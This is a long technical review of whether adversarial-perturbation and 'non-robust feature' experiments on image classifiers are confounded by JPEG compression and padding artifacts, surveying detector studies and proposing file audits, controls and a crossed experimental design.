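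Padding adds cues in two ways. First, normalisation subtracts the dataset's average colour, so a border of zeros is black if the script adds it before normalisation and close to mid-grey if it adds it afterwards. Second, attacking an already padded image adds noise to a border that was exactly constant. Pixel values in a black border can only go up, so if an L-infinity attack with a limit of 8 grey levels pushes half of them up and half down, the downward changes are lost and the border becomes about 4 levels brighter on average.

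The attack's settings can also leave a trace. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, trained a ResNet-50 to identify the attack and its size limit from the perturbation alone. It chose correctly among 17 combinations 99.4% of the time. Accuracy was still 85% when they estimated the perturbation by subtracting a JPEG-compressed copy from the attacked image. Using a stronger attack for hard-to-reach target classes may therefore give those classes a recognisable signature.

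Rounding adds a typical error of 0.29 grey levels to each value. Over a CIFAR-10 image this comes to an L2 distance of 0.063, an eighth of the limit Ilyas and colleagues used. For a 224 by 224 image it is 0.44, about 15% of their limit for Restricted ImageNet. These errors are close to random and probably do little harm. Cutting off the decimals doubles both distances and darkens every perturbed image by about half a level, a consistent difference that a network could learn. Keeping the perturbed images in memory as decimals avoids the error but creates another difference, since the clean values are whole grey levels and the perturbed ones are not.

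Saving the perturbed version of a JPEG as a full-size PNG does not by itself add a cue, because the PNG keeps the JPEG's compression trace and its pixels differ from the original's only by the perturbation and its rounding. A cue appears if the script resizes both groups and then saves the clean images as JPEGs and the perturbed ones as PNGs, because only the clean images then have a new grid of 8 by 8 blocks. Saving both groups as JPEGs removes that difference, but it also alters the perturbation and may undo a faint one.

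No published perturbation study appears to have measured how rounding or a mixture of JPEG and PNG files affects its results. The figures above for resizing, borders and rounding come from arithmetic, not experiments.

### The closest measured case: detectors of generated images

Researchers have measured the same problem in the detection of AI-generated images. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied GenImage, a large benchmark of photographs from ImageNet and pictures from eight image generators. The photographs are JPEGs, mostly at quality 96, and the generated pictures are uncompressed PNGs. The researchers suspected that detectors trained on these files had partly learned to recognise JPEG compression.

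ResNet-50 detectors trained on the original files lost accuracy sharply when the generated test images were compressed, even at quality 95. They rarely mistook photographs for generated images, but they increasingly accepted generated images as photographs. However, the detectors may not have been relying on compression cues. Generators also leave traces in the pixels, and compression may have destroyed the ones the detectors used.

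To rule that out, Grommelt and colleagues turned to photographs. They took uncompressed portraits from FFHQ, a collection of real faces, and compressed them to different degrees. A detector trained on photographs and pictures from the generator Midjourney classified them as follows:

| Format of the photographs | Correctly classified as natural |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
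| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 99.99% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

These photographs were real, so compression had no generator traces to destroy, yet it made the detector more likely to classify them as natural. The detector might have been responding to the loss of fine detail rather than to JPEG rounding. That is less plausible at quality 95, because compression at quality 95 removes very little detail but still cut the error rate from about 20% to 5%.

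Image size was a second cue. Each generator produces pictures of a fixed size, whereas the photographs vary, with many at around 450 pixels a side. A loader that scales everything to 224 pixels halves the sides of such a photograph but shrinks those of a 256-pixel picture by only an eighth, and the amount of shrinking affects the fine detail. Grommelt and colleagues tested the detectors on photographs of many sizes, and most made more mistakes on those about as large as the generated pictures in their training data. For example, a detector trained on 128-pixel pictures failed mainly on photographs with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The test required detectors trained on files with matching compression, because the others classified nearly every photograph correctly from its JPEG traces, which hid the effect of size.

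Grommelt and colleagues then trained detectors on matched data. When they matched only the compression, by using photographs of JPEG quality 96 and saving the generated pictures at the same quality, accuracy on test images compressed at quality 95 rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. Accuracy on pictures from unfamiliar generators improved only marginally. They had expected it to fall, because the JPEG cue was the same for every generator and should have been helping detectors transfer to new ones. One of their explanations is that some generators imitate the compression traces in their own training photographs, so detectors had learned to tell real traces from imitations.

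Accuracy rose much more when they matched size as well. The average across the generators went from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a vision transformer, even though the training set had shrunk from about 320,000 images to 75,000. This experiment covered only the three generators with 512-pixel output. It also balanced the image content and compressed the PNG test images, so the effect of size alone is unknown. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion, however, became about 7 points worse at recognising pictures from Wukong, a generator with the same output size, which suggests that the shared size had inflated the earlier result.

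Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, found a similar pattern in DIRE, a detector that compares an image with a generative model's reconstruction of it. DIRE's average AUC was at least 0.997 on three test collections whose real photographs were JPEGs, but only 0.397 and 0.455 on two whose photographs were uncompressed. For images from DALL·E 2 alone, the AUC was 0.999 against JPEG photographs and 0.447 against uncompressed ones. Compression seems to explain much of the pattern but not all of it, because the photographs also differ in other ways and DIRE averaged only 0.534 on LSUN, another collection of JPEGs.

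These results concern generated images and apply only partly to perturbed ones. A generated image may never have been a JPEG, whereas a perturbed photograph usually shares its original's JPEG history. The results apply most closely when a script recompresses the clean images but not the perturbed ones. The FFHQ result shows that a network can become very sensitive to such a difference, even at high quality settings.

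### What newer datasets do about it

Some recent studies pass all images through the same final step. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) converts real and generated images to JPEG with byte-identical quantisation tables. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) retrains its detector on an all-PNG training set as a check. The retrained detector remained accurate on PNG files and on JPEGs of quality 95 and 75, which is good evidence that the method can work without the format difference. However, the paper's main experiments still use JPEG photographs and PNG generated images.

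Uncorrected differences in file format can reverse the apparent effect of compression. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector seemed to improve when the GenImage test images were compressed at quality 50. The paper attributes this to the added compression degrading the JPEG photographs less than the PNG pictures. Correcting the format difference changed how accuracy varied with compression, but not the ranking of the generators.

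Saving all images in the same format at the end does not erase differences left by earlier compression. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a dataset whose real images arrived as WebP, another compressed format, and whose generated images arrived as JPEG. Saving both as JPEG would have created a new cue, because only the generated images had an earlier JPEG grid that aligned with the new one. Two aligned rounds of compression leave a distinctive pattern. If the first save makes a coefficient a multiple of 6 and the second rounds it to a multiple of 5, then 6, 12, 18 and 24 become 5, 10, 20 and 25, and the value 15 hardly ever occurs.

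Ding, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) standardised their files most thoroughly, in the benchmark *AIGI-26*. They gave its 253,200 real and generated images the same eight sizes in balanced numbers, corrected the orientation, removed the metadata, and saved everything at JPEG quality 100 with 4:2:0 subsampling. The headers no longer reveal whether an image is real or generated, but the pixels still might, because quality 100 rounds so finely that it barely disturbs traces of earlier processing. The real images were also cropped and resized to reach the standard sizes, whereas the generators produced most of the other images at those sizes directly.

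The widest format in AIGI-26 has a potential padding cue. Ding and colleagues added mirrored and blurred strips to the sides of the real photographs to fill the frame, while the generated images did not require this padding. There is little sign that detectors used the strips. Most of the 17 detectors were no more accurate on this format than on average, and several were clearly worse. Ding and colleagues' own detector uses only a central square of each image during testing, which excludes the strips.

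Another approach is to make each generated image from a real one, so that content and size match. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reviews several training sets of this kind. Perturbation experiments already have this advantage, because every perturbed image has an original with the same content. They lose it only if the two files are handled differently before classification.

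### Empty margins in MNIST

In one published case, a dataset's margins made perturbed images easy to recognise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-examined ten methods for detecting adversarial perturbations. One of them, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns ranked by how much of the dataset's variation each accounts for. Perturbed images contained more of the lowest-ranked patterns, which account for almost no variation in normal images.

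Carlini and Wagner reproduced this result on the MNIST digits and then looked for the cause. Most pixels in the digits' empty border are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 principal components together accounted for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, and the final components were concentrated on those border pixels. The attacks had given the border small positive values. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the same analysis found no detectable difference between perturbed and clean images. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the detector relied on an artifact of MNIST rather than an intrinsic property of adversarial perturbations. They add that an attack might avoid detection by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

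MNIST's margins reveal almost perfectly whether an attack has touched an image, even if they are empty for both 3s and 8s and so cannot help a classifier tell those digits apart. An audit that only compares the borders of different classes would miss this problem.

### Perturbations shaped by the network's own padding

A perturbation can also be unusually strong or weak at the border because of the network's padding. Most networks fill the space beyond the image with zeros, but other padding modes mirror the image, repeat the outermost pixels, or wrap around to the opposite side. With zeros, a 3 by 3 filter reads an interior pixel from nine positions but an edge pixel from only six. With mirrored or repeated pixels, the filter can read the same pixel more than once from a single position. The attack follows the gradient through every convolution layer, so padding can affect which parts of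 the image the attack changes.

Gavrikov and Keuper, in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 with each of the four modes. They attacked 1,000 test images and averaged the size of the successful perturbations at each position. The results depended on the attack:

- Under an L-infinity limit, an adaptive version of projected gradient descent made larger changes at the borders than elsewhere.
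- The Square attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, made smaller changes at the borders. This may come partly from the attack itself, since a square placed at random inside an image covers edge pixels less often than central ones.
- Under an L2 limit, the changes were mostly in the centre. With mirrored or repeated pixels, gradient attacks also produced a rise at the edge.

After adversarial training, most of the border effects under the L-infinity limit disappeared.

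The network's padding is the same for every class, but it can still concentrate an L-infinity perturbation at the border, where a padding cue in the dataset would be. A strong border can therefore appear even if the dataset's borders carry no information about the label. The network's padding also affects the border-energy test described earlier. Gavrikov and Keuper used an L2 limit of 0.5, the same as Ilyas and colleagues on CIFAR-10, and found the perturbations mainly in the centre. The 12.1% share expected from an even spread is therefore probably too high a baseline for the outermost ring, and the test could miss a real padding cue if the ring's share stays below it.

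Changing the padding mode helps to separate the two explanations. The researcher retrains the source model with another mode, repeats the attack on the same images, and compares the border's share for each target class. If the network's padding is responsible, the share should change in much the same way for every target. If the dataset has a padding cue, the share should stay higher for the targets whose photographs have the distinctive border.

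The comparison between targets is essential because a border effect that survives a change of padding mode may still come from the network. In Gavrikov and Keuper's experiments, the perturbations had broadly similar distributions in all four modes, except for the gradient attack under the L2 limit. Removing the padding would be a stronger test. Gavrikov and Keuper expected networks without padding to show no border effects, but they reported only the networks' accuracy, which fell from 90.3% to 87.2% on clean images. They also tested only one architecture and one dataset, in which the objects are usually centred.

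### A file check before any analysis

Inspecting the headers can reveal a serious problem even when accuracy is high. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested detectors on 2,000 faces, half photographs and half generated, and the best detector reached an AUC of 0.996. They then examined the first 250 files of each class. All the photographs in that sample had one quantisation table and all the generated faces had another, so the header was enough to tell them apart. Singh and colleagues checked only because a reviewer asked, and they cannot say how much of the detectors' accuracy came from compression.

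For a perturbation experiment, the check can be short:

1. Run the whole pipeline with the perturbation set to zero, and load the results alongside the clean images that the analysis will use. Every pixel should match. If an exact match is impossible, train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it does better than chance on held-out images, the file handling alone is detectable.
2. List the file format, quantisation tables, chroma subsampling and dimensions for clean and perturbed files, and again for each label. A setting that occurs in only one group is a reason to rebuild the files.
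3. Reload the perturbed files, subtract the clean versions, and compare the differences with the attack's limit. A steady darkening of about half a grey level suggests that the script cut off the decimals. The run with zero perturbation can miss this error because its pixel values are already whole numbers.
4. Count how many images in each group have an exactly constant border. If only the clean ones do, keep the attack away from the border or leave the border out of the comparison.
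5. For each label, count the failed attacks, the files copied unchanged and the attack settings used. If these differ between labels, repeat the attack with the same settings for all and apply one rule to the failures, then check the counts again.

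## Controls that separate artifact cues from visual features

Even when a file check finds that the experiment has added no cues, compression and padding may still predict the class in the original dataset. To break that link, researchers have to change the training images, the source model, the perturbations or the test set. Most of these changes also remove some visual detail, so each needs a comparison to measure how much of the effect comes from that loss.

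### One file pipeline for every image

The easiest control is a single script that decodes, resizes, pads, rounds and saves every image in the same way, regardless of its class or whether it is perturbed. This prevents new cues, but it does not erase traces of earlier compression. It also takes some computing time and may reduce image quality further.

*Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Compression-History Forgery Screening* (Mandala, 2026) describes this problem in CASIA v2.0, a collection of authentic and doctored photographs. About 60% of the doctored files are TIFFs, and none of the authentic ones are. Checking only whether a file was a TIFF gave an AUC of 0.80 for detecting doctored images, and using all the file records gave 0.92. Mandala's own detector ignores these records and measures how the pixels respond to further compression. It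 scored 0.971 on the mixed files, 0.952 after Mandala saved everything as JPEG at quality 95, and 0.842 at quality 75. Doctoring also leaves compression inconsistencies, so the old file formats account for only part of the remaining score.

The double-rounding pattern described in the last section is also a sign of earlier compression. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021) illustrates it with an image saved at quality 70 and then at 90. According to *Deep Multi-scale Discriminative Networks for Double JPEG Compression Forensics* (2019), the pattern is harder to see when the second compression is stronger than the first.

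A network can recover much of the first quantisation table. Niu, Tondi and colleagues (2019), in *Primary Quantization Matrix Estimation of Double Compressed JPEG Images via CNN*, trained one on patches of 64 by 64 pixels whose last save was at quality 90. When the first save was at quality 75, the network got 82% of the 15 steps it estimated exactly right. Shifting the block grid between the two saves, as cropping does, lowered this only to 73%. When both saves used quality 90 on the same grid, the network got only 3% right, but shifting the grid raised this to 72%. Cropping before the final save therefore does not hide the first one. *A New Benchmark and Model for Challenging Image Manipulation Detection* (2023) reports that some traces remain even when both saves use identical tables and grids.

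Headers record only the last compression, as *Deep Learning-based Compression Detection for explainable Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) points out, so identical headers do not show that the pipeline worked. A better check is to train a classifier on the new pixels to predict the setting recorded in the original header. The images should all come from one class, so that the classifier can rely less on their content, and the check is worth repeating for several classes. If the classifier does better than chance, traces of the original compression remain.

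### Compression settings that do not depend on class

The next control breaks the link by assigning each training image a random JPEG setting. When Stojnić and colleagues did this, their network's embeddings predicted the JPEG setting only slightly better than chance. Both the broken link and the variety of settings may have contributed to this result.

Researchers can separate the effect of a link between class and JPEG setting from the effect of recompression by making two copies of the dataset. For the first, they shuffle the recorded JPEG settings within each class and save every image at its new setting. For the second, they do the same but shuffle the settings across the whole dataset. Both copies contain the same mix of settings, and most images in both are compressed a second time at a setting that differs from their first. Only the second copy breaks the link between class and the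 latest setting, so if models trained on the two copies differ consistently, the link is the likely cause.

Shuffling compression settings across the whole dataset still leaves a chance association between class and setting. For ImageNet, its Cramér's V would be about 0.028. Giving every class the same share of each setting removes nearly all of this association. Both copies retain traces of the first compression, so comparing them probably understates the effect of the original link. The comparison also requires the original headers. CIFAR-10 has none, so researchers can assign settings at random but cannot make the matching copy that keeps the natural link.

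### Borders cropped or randomised

Cropping removes both the colour and the width of a border, provided the crop is deeper than the widest border in the dataset. It also removes part of the scene. Cutting off the outermost ring of pixels removes 12% of a CIFAR-10 image, and cutting 28 pixels from every side removes 44% of a 224-pixel image.

Replacing each border with a random colour keeps the whole picture, but the border's width still reveals the original aspect ratio. Researchers can hide the width by adding random amounts of padding on all sides and scaling the result back to the usual size, though this makes the objects smaller and more varied in size. They should do this before shuffling the compression settings. Otherwise the photograph carries a compression trace that the new border lacks, and the edge of that trace reveals the width.

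If the border-only classifier from the audit still does better than chance when trained on the new strips alone, some property of the padding depends on the class, and the control has failed.

### Making the source model less sensitive

Researchers can also train the source model to respond less to compression instead of changing the files. In one of two approaches they tried on ordinary ImageNet, Stojnić and colleagues added random blur, colour changes (colour jitter) and conversion to grayscale to the usual training. Blur alone noticeably reduced sensitivity to JPEG settings and resizing but hardly affected sensitivity to camera settings. The combination reduced both.

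Their other method leaves the trained network alone and adds one linear layer after it. A linear classifier learns to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output. The layer then learns to make those predictions uninformative and to push apart images that share a setting, while staying close to the network's original output. The two steps alternate ten times. The results for a ResNet-50 were:

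| Change to the model | JPEG setting predicted | Camera make predicted | Accuracy gap caused by JPEG | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 points | 78.2% |
| Blur, colour jitter, grayscale | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 points | 77.3% |
| Added linear layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 points | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 points | 76.5% |

Guessing would identify the JPEG setting 16.7% of the time and the camera make 11.1%. The gap is the difference between the favourable and unfavourable compression arrangements described earlier. Each method reduced the gap substantially, and the two together nearly closed it, but the network still encoded compression. The abstract describes the mitigation as causing no loss in performance. That is a better description of the large pretrained encoders, whose accuracy held steady or rose slightly with the added layer, than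 of this ResNet-50, which lost 1.7 points with both methods. The network trained with the extra augmentations did better on unusual test sets, scoring 37.7% instead of 34.5% on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and 30.0% instead of 26.4% on sketches.

The augmentations have a serious drawback as a control for perturbation experiments, because blur and grayscale discourage a network from using fine detail and colour whether these come from JPEG compression or an animal's coat. If the students of a source model trained this way did worse, the cause could be the loss of compression cues or of real visual features. The linear layer targets compression more directly, but it mainly removes information that a linear classifier can extract from the embedding, and an attack that uses the gradient of the whole network may still exploit the rest.

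Suppressing one cue can also make a network rely more on another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) trained a network to distinguish urban from country cars, using images of cars pasted onto backgrounds with a second object beside them. The background and the second object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. After ordinary training, accuracy fell by 14.6 points when the background was unusual and by 11.3 when the object was. The researchers then used group DRO, which gives extra weight to the groups a network handles worst, and labelled only the backgrounds. The drop for unusual backgrounds shrank to 4.2 points, but the drop for unusual objects grew to 26.9. When they labelled both cues, both drops were smaller than after ordinary training, though accuracy on typical images fell from 97.6% to 91.6%.

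Li and colleagues report the same effect on ImageNet, but with weaker evidence. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark, and adding one to the test photographs raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points. In a model trained to rely less on texture, the gain was 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three photographs.

Stojnić and colleagues say that their results contradict this finding, since reducing sensitivity to JPEG settings also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras. The two results may conflict less than this suggests, because JPEG, resizing and camera traces are all fine pixel patterns, which a network may detect with much the same filters, whereas a background and a separate object have little in common. Neither experiment tested whether a network relies more on borders when compression cues are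 removed. Randomising both at once and then measuring the network's sensitivity to each is therefore safer.

Many correction methods need labels marking which images carry the cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that this requirement limits the methods' practical use, and that choosing between models becomes unreliable when the validation set has too few images that break the usual pairing of cue and class. ImageNet's headers supply the labels for compression, but model selection remains unreliable unless researchers also shuffle the compression settings in the validation images they use for tuning.

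### Perturbations confined to the interior

The researcher can prevent an attack from adding padding cues by resetting every pixel outside a chosen central region to its original value after each step. The attack can still add a compression trace to the interior. The original border also stays in place, and in the shifted-target set it is paired with the wrong label.

Keeping the attack out of the border leaves it less room, which may weaken it for reasons unrelated to padding. This effect can be measured with a second attack that must avoid a region of similar importance away from the border. Under an L2 limit, that region is better matched to the border by the share of the perturbation's squared L2 norm it receives when the attack is unrestricted than by area, because Gavrikov and Keuper found that L2-limited perturbations lie mostly in the centre.

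If the control has failed, the border pixels differ from the originals after the files are reloaded. Saving as PNG avoids this problem, but saving as JPEG can cause it, because a change to one pixel can spread through its whole 8 by 8 block and, with 4:2:0 subsampling, through a 16 by 16 area of colour.

### A sham perturbation of equal size and spectrum

A sham perturbation tests whether the student depends on the attack's particular pattern or only on a disturbance of the same strength. To make one, the researcher uses a Fourier transform to express a real perturbation as a sum of waves, shifts each wave by a random amount, and adds the waves back together. The sham has the same L2 size and the same amount of detail at each frequency, but its pattern is scrambled. Using the same random shifts for red, green and blue preserves the relations between the colours. If the attack has an L-infinity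 limit, some pixels of the sham will exceed it, and clipping them slightly alters the spectrum.

A CIFAR-10 student trained on shams should score about 10% with random targets and close to zero with shifted ones. A clearly higher score would mean that the amount of detail at each frequency already carries label information.

Dziugaite and colleagues used an early version of this control when they shuffled the compression errors in their tests. But shuffling pixels also changes the spectrum, so their control matched only the sizes of the errors.

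Each image needs its own random shifts, because a scrambled pattern repeated across all images with the same target would be easy to learn and would teach the student nothing about clean images. In *Availability attacks create shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations designed to spoil training data are similarly easy for a network to learn, because they are almost linearly separable by label.

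Scrambling destroys visual features, such as the outline of a wing, as thoroughly as it destroys JPEG rounding patterns, so this sham control cannot separate the two kinds of cue. A more specific control uses no attack. The researcher saves each image at a JPEG setting typical of the target class, attaches the target label, and trains a student on the results. If that student beats chance on the original test images, compression alone can teach a student something about the classes. This result would not show whether attacks use compression cues.

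### Why recompressing the perturbed images is a poor test

JPEG compression removes faint perturbations whatever they encode. If a new student trained on recompressed random-target or shifted-target images is less accurate, that drop does not by itself show that the perturbations contained compression traces.

Dziugaite and colleagues found in 2016 that JPEG compression can undo weak attacks but not strong ones. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) cites an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which even quality 10 reversed at most 30% of successful one-step attacks of 16 grey levels. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues varied the JPEG quality on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, saving the images at quality 100, which barely rounds the coefficients, gave the largest improvement against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that works.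 Das and colleagues suggested that chroma subsampling was removing the perturbation. Heavier compression helped up to a point, then seemed to cause its own errors.

Those studies tested whether an attack still fooled a finished classifier. The perturbation experiments ask what a new classifier learns, and for that question the closest evidence comes from perturbations made to spoil training data. Liu and colleagues found that simple compression, either JPEG or a reduction in colour information, weakened all 12 methods they tried. A table in *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) shows how little this reveals about the content of a perturbation. It gives the test accuracy of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 after various treatments. The targeted perturbations are of the kind Fowl and colleagues made, while the error-minimising ones make the training images too easy, so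 that a network learns little from what they depict:

| Treatment | No perturbation | Targeted | Error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 25.9% | 10.1% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 90.9% | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 85.2% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.7% | 88.7% | 33.0% |
| Grayscale | 92.8% | 26.4% | 69.3% |

Random noise and grayscale had very different effects on the two kinds of perturbation, so the perturbations must differ greatly. JPEG removed nearly all the harm from both. Against the targeted kind, noise worked about as well as JPEG, even though noise has no block grid or quantisation table. Recovery after JPEG compression is therefore not evidence that these perturbations contained compression traces.

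*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) offers a partial explanation from work on image generators that learn a new concept from a few pictures. Before compression, the pixel differences from the clean images clustered around two values. After compression at quality 25, they followed a single bell curve, as if random errors had replaced the optimised pattern.

Surviving compression is equally uninformative about whether a perturbation is an artifact cue or a visual feature. In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, compression raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on four kinds of protected images by 38% on average. The simulated JPEG step mentioned earlier made the paper's own perturbations much more resistant, even at quality settings other than the simulated one. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) achieved similar resistance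 by spreading the perturbation over all frequencies, and classifiers trained on its images stayed near chance across a wide range of JPEG qualities. Survival evidently depends on how a perturbation is built, and either an artifact cue or a visual feature could be built to survive or to fail.

Recompression is somewhat more useful when compared with a second treatment, such as noise, tuned so that the perturbations fool the source model equally often after either one. If the student loses much more accuracy after JPEG than after noise, something specific to JPEG may be involved. This is only a hint, because JPEG and noise damage different frequencies.

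### Changing the test images

Researchers can also reprocess the test set, without changing the student, so that a cue no longer helps it classify images. Using the same two shuffles, they make one copy of the test set by exchanging JPEG settings only within classes and another by exchanging them across all classes. Recompression lowers the quality of both copies, so a student that does worse on the across-class copy was benefiting from the link between class and compression. Researchers can treat borders the same way by exchanging their widths and colours, at least where the border is separate from the scene.

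The first compression remains a weakness because its trace still depends on the class in both copies. The classifier that looks for the original setting will reveal this. An alternative is to select equal numbers of images from each class that already share the same quantisation table and subsampling. This requires no second compression, but it leaves fewer images, and possibly unusual ones. Mandala similarly kept only the JPEG files, 9,501 of the 12,614 images. The detector's AUC rose to 0.990, which is good evidence that the detector had not depended on the TIFFs, although the remaining JPEGs may still have differed in quality.

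A separately collected test set can also break links that nobody recorded, such as those involving cameras or resizing software. It doesn't remove habits that all sources share, like white backgrounds in catalogue photographs. This control takes the most work, because someone has to find and label the images, and a lower score is difficult to interpret because the new images may be harder. The score of Mandala's detector fell from 0.990 to 0.708 on an outside collection of spliced images, but that collection differed from CASIA in more than its file histories.

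Researchers therefore need a reference model, trained on correctly labelled images and about as accurate as the student on the original test set. If both models lose 10 points of accuracy on the new images, the loss is not evidence for or against reliance on artifact cues. If the student loses much more, reliance on a cue is one possible explanation. Researchers can audit the new files to see whether the control has failed. It has failed if each class still has the same typical settings as before, because the settings are then still linked to the class.

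### A crossed design

The most informative experiment combines two of these controls and uses two copies of the training and test images. For a fair comparison, the copy that stands in for the original data should have its settings shuffled within classes, and the randomised copy should have them shuffled across the whole dataset. The experiment trains a source model on each copy, uses each model to compute a shifted-target set from the same randomised images, trains a student on each set, and tests both students on both versions of the test images. Because the starting images are the same, the two sets differ only in their perturbations. ImageNet suits this experiment better than CIFAR-10 because its JPEG headers are available.

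The predictions differ according to what the perturbations carry:

| Source model's data | Test images | Artifact cues only | Visual features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | High | High | High |
| Original | Reprocessed | Low | High | Lower |
| Randomised | Original | Low | High | Depends on the visual features |
| Randomised | Reprocessed | Low | High | Same as on original images |

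With shifted targets, a "low" accuracy can be worse than guessing. In the two-feature example, the four accuracies would be 61.6%, 35.0%, 15.9% and 15.9%. "Artifact cues" refers only to the compression and padding that the experiment randomises, so if the students were using an unrecorded camera trace, the results would look like those in the column for visual features.

No single row settles the matter. Reprocessing may make the images harder for every student, and a source model trained on randomised data may respond less to fine detail in general. The useful quantity is the difference between two gaps:

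$$D=(A_{OO}-A_{OR})-(A_{RO}-A_{RR})$$

A is a student's accuracy. The first letter shows whether its source model had original (O) or randomised (R) data, and the second shows whether the test images were original (O) or reprocessed (R). Any loss that reprocessing causes equally in both students cancels out in D. D should be near zero if the accuracy comes from visual features alone, and positive if a compression or padding cue contributes.

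The size of the test set limits how small a D is detectable. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy p near 50%, the standard error of one accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{10{,}000}}=0.005,$$

or half a percentage point. If the four accuracies came from separate test images, the standard error of D would be one point, so a D below about 2 points could easily be chance. Using the same photographs in both versions of the test set helps. Suppose reprocessing turns 6% of a student's answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. The 2-point loss then has a standard error of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 for two separate sets of photographs.

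These figures cover only the choice of test images. Results also vary with each network's random starting weights, the order of its training images and, here, the random shuffle of settings. Training details matter a great deal in this experiment. The original shifted-target result on CIFAR-10 was 43.7%, while the 2026 replication got 33.4%, a difference many times larger than the sampling error. The researcher should train several source models on each version of the data, because students trained on one set of perturbations all inherit the quirks of the same source model. The researcher should then calculate the gap between the two test sets for each source model's student and compare the two groups of gaps. If the gaps within each group had a standard deviation of 2 points, five source models per group would give D a standard error of about 1.3 points.

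A D near zero is informative only if the experiment could have detected a real cue. To check this, the researcher can add a third group of source models, tying JPEG settings to class in their training images, as Stojnić and colleagues did, and test their students on images with the same link. Weakening the link step by step would show the smallest one that produces a measurable D. If even a strong link produces no measurable D, either attacks do not pass compression cues on to students or the experiment is too insensitive, and the JPEG-setting sham would help distinguish these explanations.

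## What can still be attributed to learned visual features

Nobody has yet run the crossed design, so the case for visual features rests on less direct evidence. The usual argument goes like this:

1. An attack changes patterns that the source model uses to predict the label.
2. Students trained on the perturbed images, under labels that do not match the visible objects, classify new images far better than those labels should allow.
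3. The perturbations therefore contain patterns that predict the label in new images.
4. Image classifiers therefore rely on visual features that people overlook.

The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues support the first three steps well. The last step also assumes that whatever predicts the label in the new images belongs to the objects or scenes they show. This assumption fails if the new images share the training set's artifact cues. In the two-feature example, shuffling the cue among the new images cut the student's accuracy from 67.6% to 38.3%.

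The confound doesn't affect the weaker conclusion that the perturbations contain patterns that are useful in this dataset. The formal claim of Ilyas and colleagues requires only this, so finding that the perturbations contain a compression trace that predicts "frog" would confirm it. The same finding would count against the popular reading of their result, that networks use real details of frogs that people miss. The difference matters in practice because a detail of a frog's skin should still appear in photographs from another website, but a compression trace may not.

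### Students tested on rebuilt images

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) ask what non-robust features respond to and distinguish three types of pattern. Type A patterns are large and recognisable, like the shape of a dog, and robust features respond to them. Type B patterns are small components of type A patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They predict the class but look meaningless by themselves, and small perturbations can disturb them. Type C patterns are dataset artifacts that predict the label independently of the robust features. A compression trace would be type C. A single non-robust feature might respond to a mixture of types B and C.

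To test whether students learn type B patterns, Springer and colleagues needed test images in which type C patterns no longer predicted the label. They rebuilt each test image x by the method of Ilyas and colleagues' companion experiment, with another random test image as the starting point and an adversarially trained model to guide the changes:

$$\min_{x_r}\lVert R(x_r)-R(x)\rVert$$

R is the output of the robust model's last internal layer. The rebuilt image x_r keeps the label of x. Any compression trace in the starting image is unrelated to that label. A robust model should not respond to the faint trace in x, so the rebuilding should not copy that trace into x_r. A student trained on the rebuilt images can then beat chance only if it learned something that accompanies robust features.

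The table gives accuracies in per cent. The fractions are the L2 sizes of the perturbations used to train the rebuilding model, and larger values mean a more robust model. ImageNet-9 has the same nine classes as Restricted ImageNet, but its images are 64 by 64 pixels.

| Test images | Original | Rebuilt, ordinary model | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary classifier | 94.1 | 58.3 | 79.9 | 75.1 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
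| CIFAR-10, random-target student | 46.8 | 38.8 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10, shifted-target student | 21.9 | 31.8 | 11.1 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 13.2 |
| ImageNet-9, ordinary classifier | 94.8 | 51.9 | 76.3 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 47.2 |
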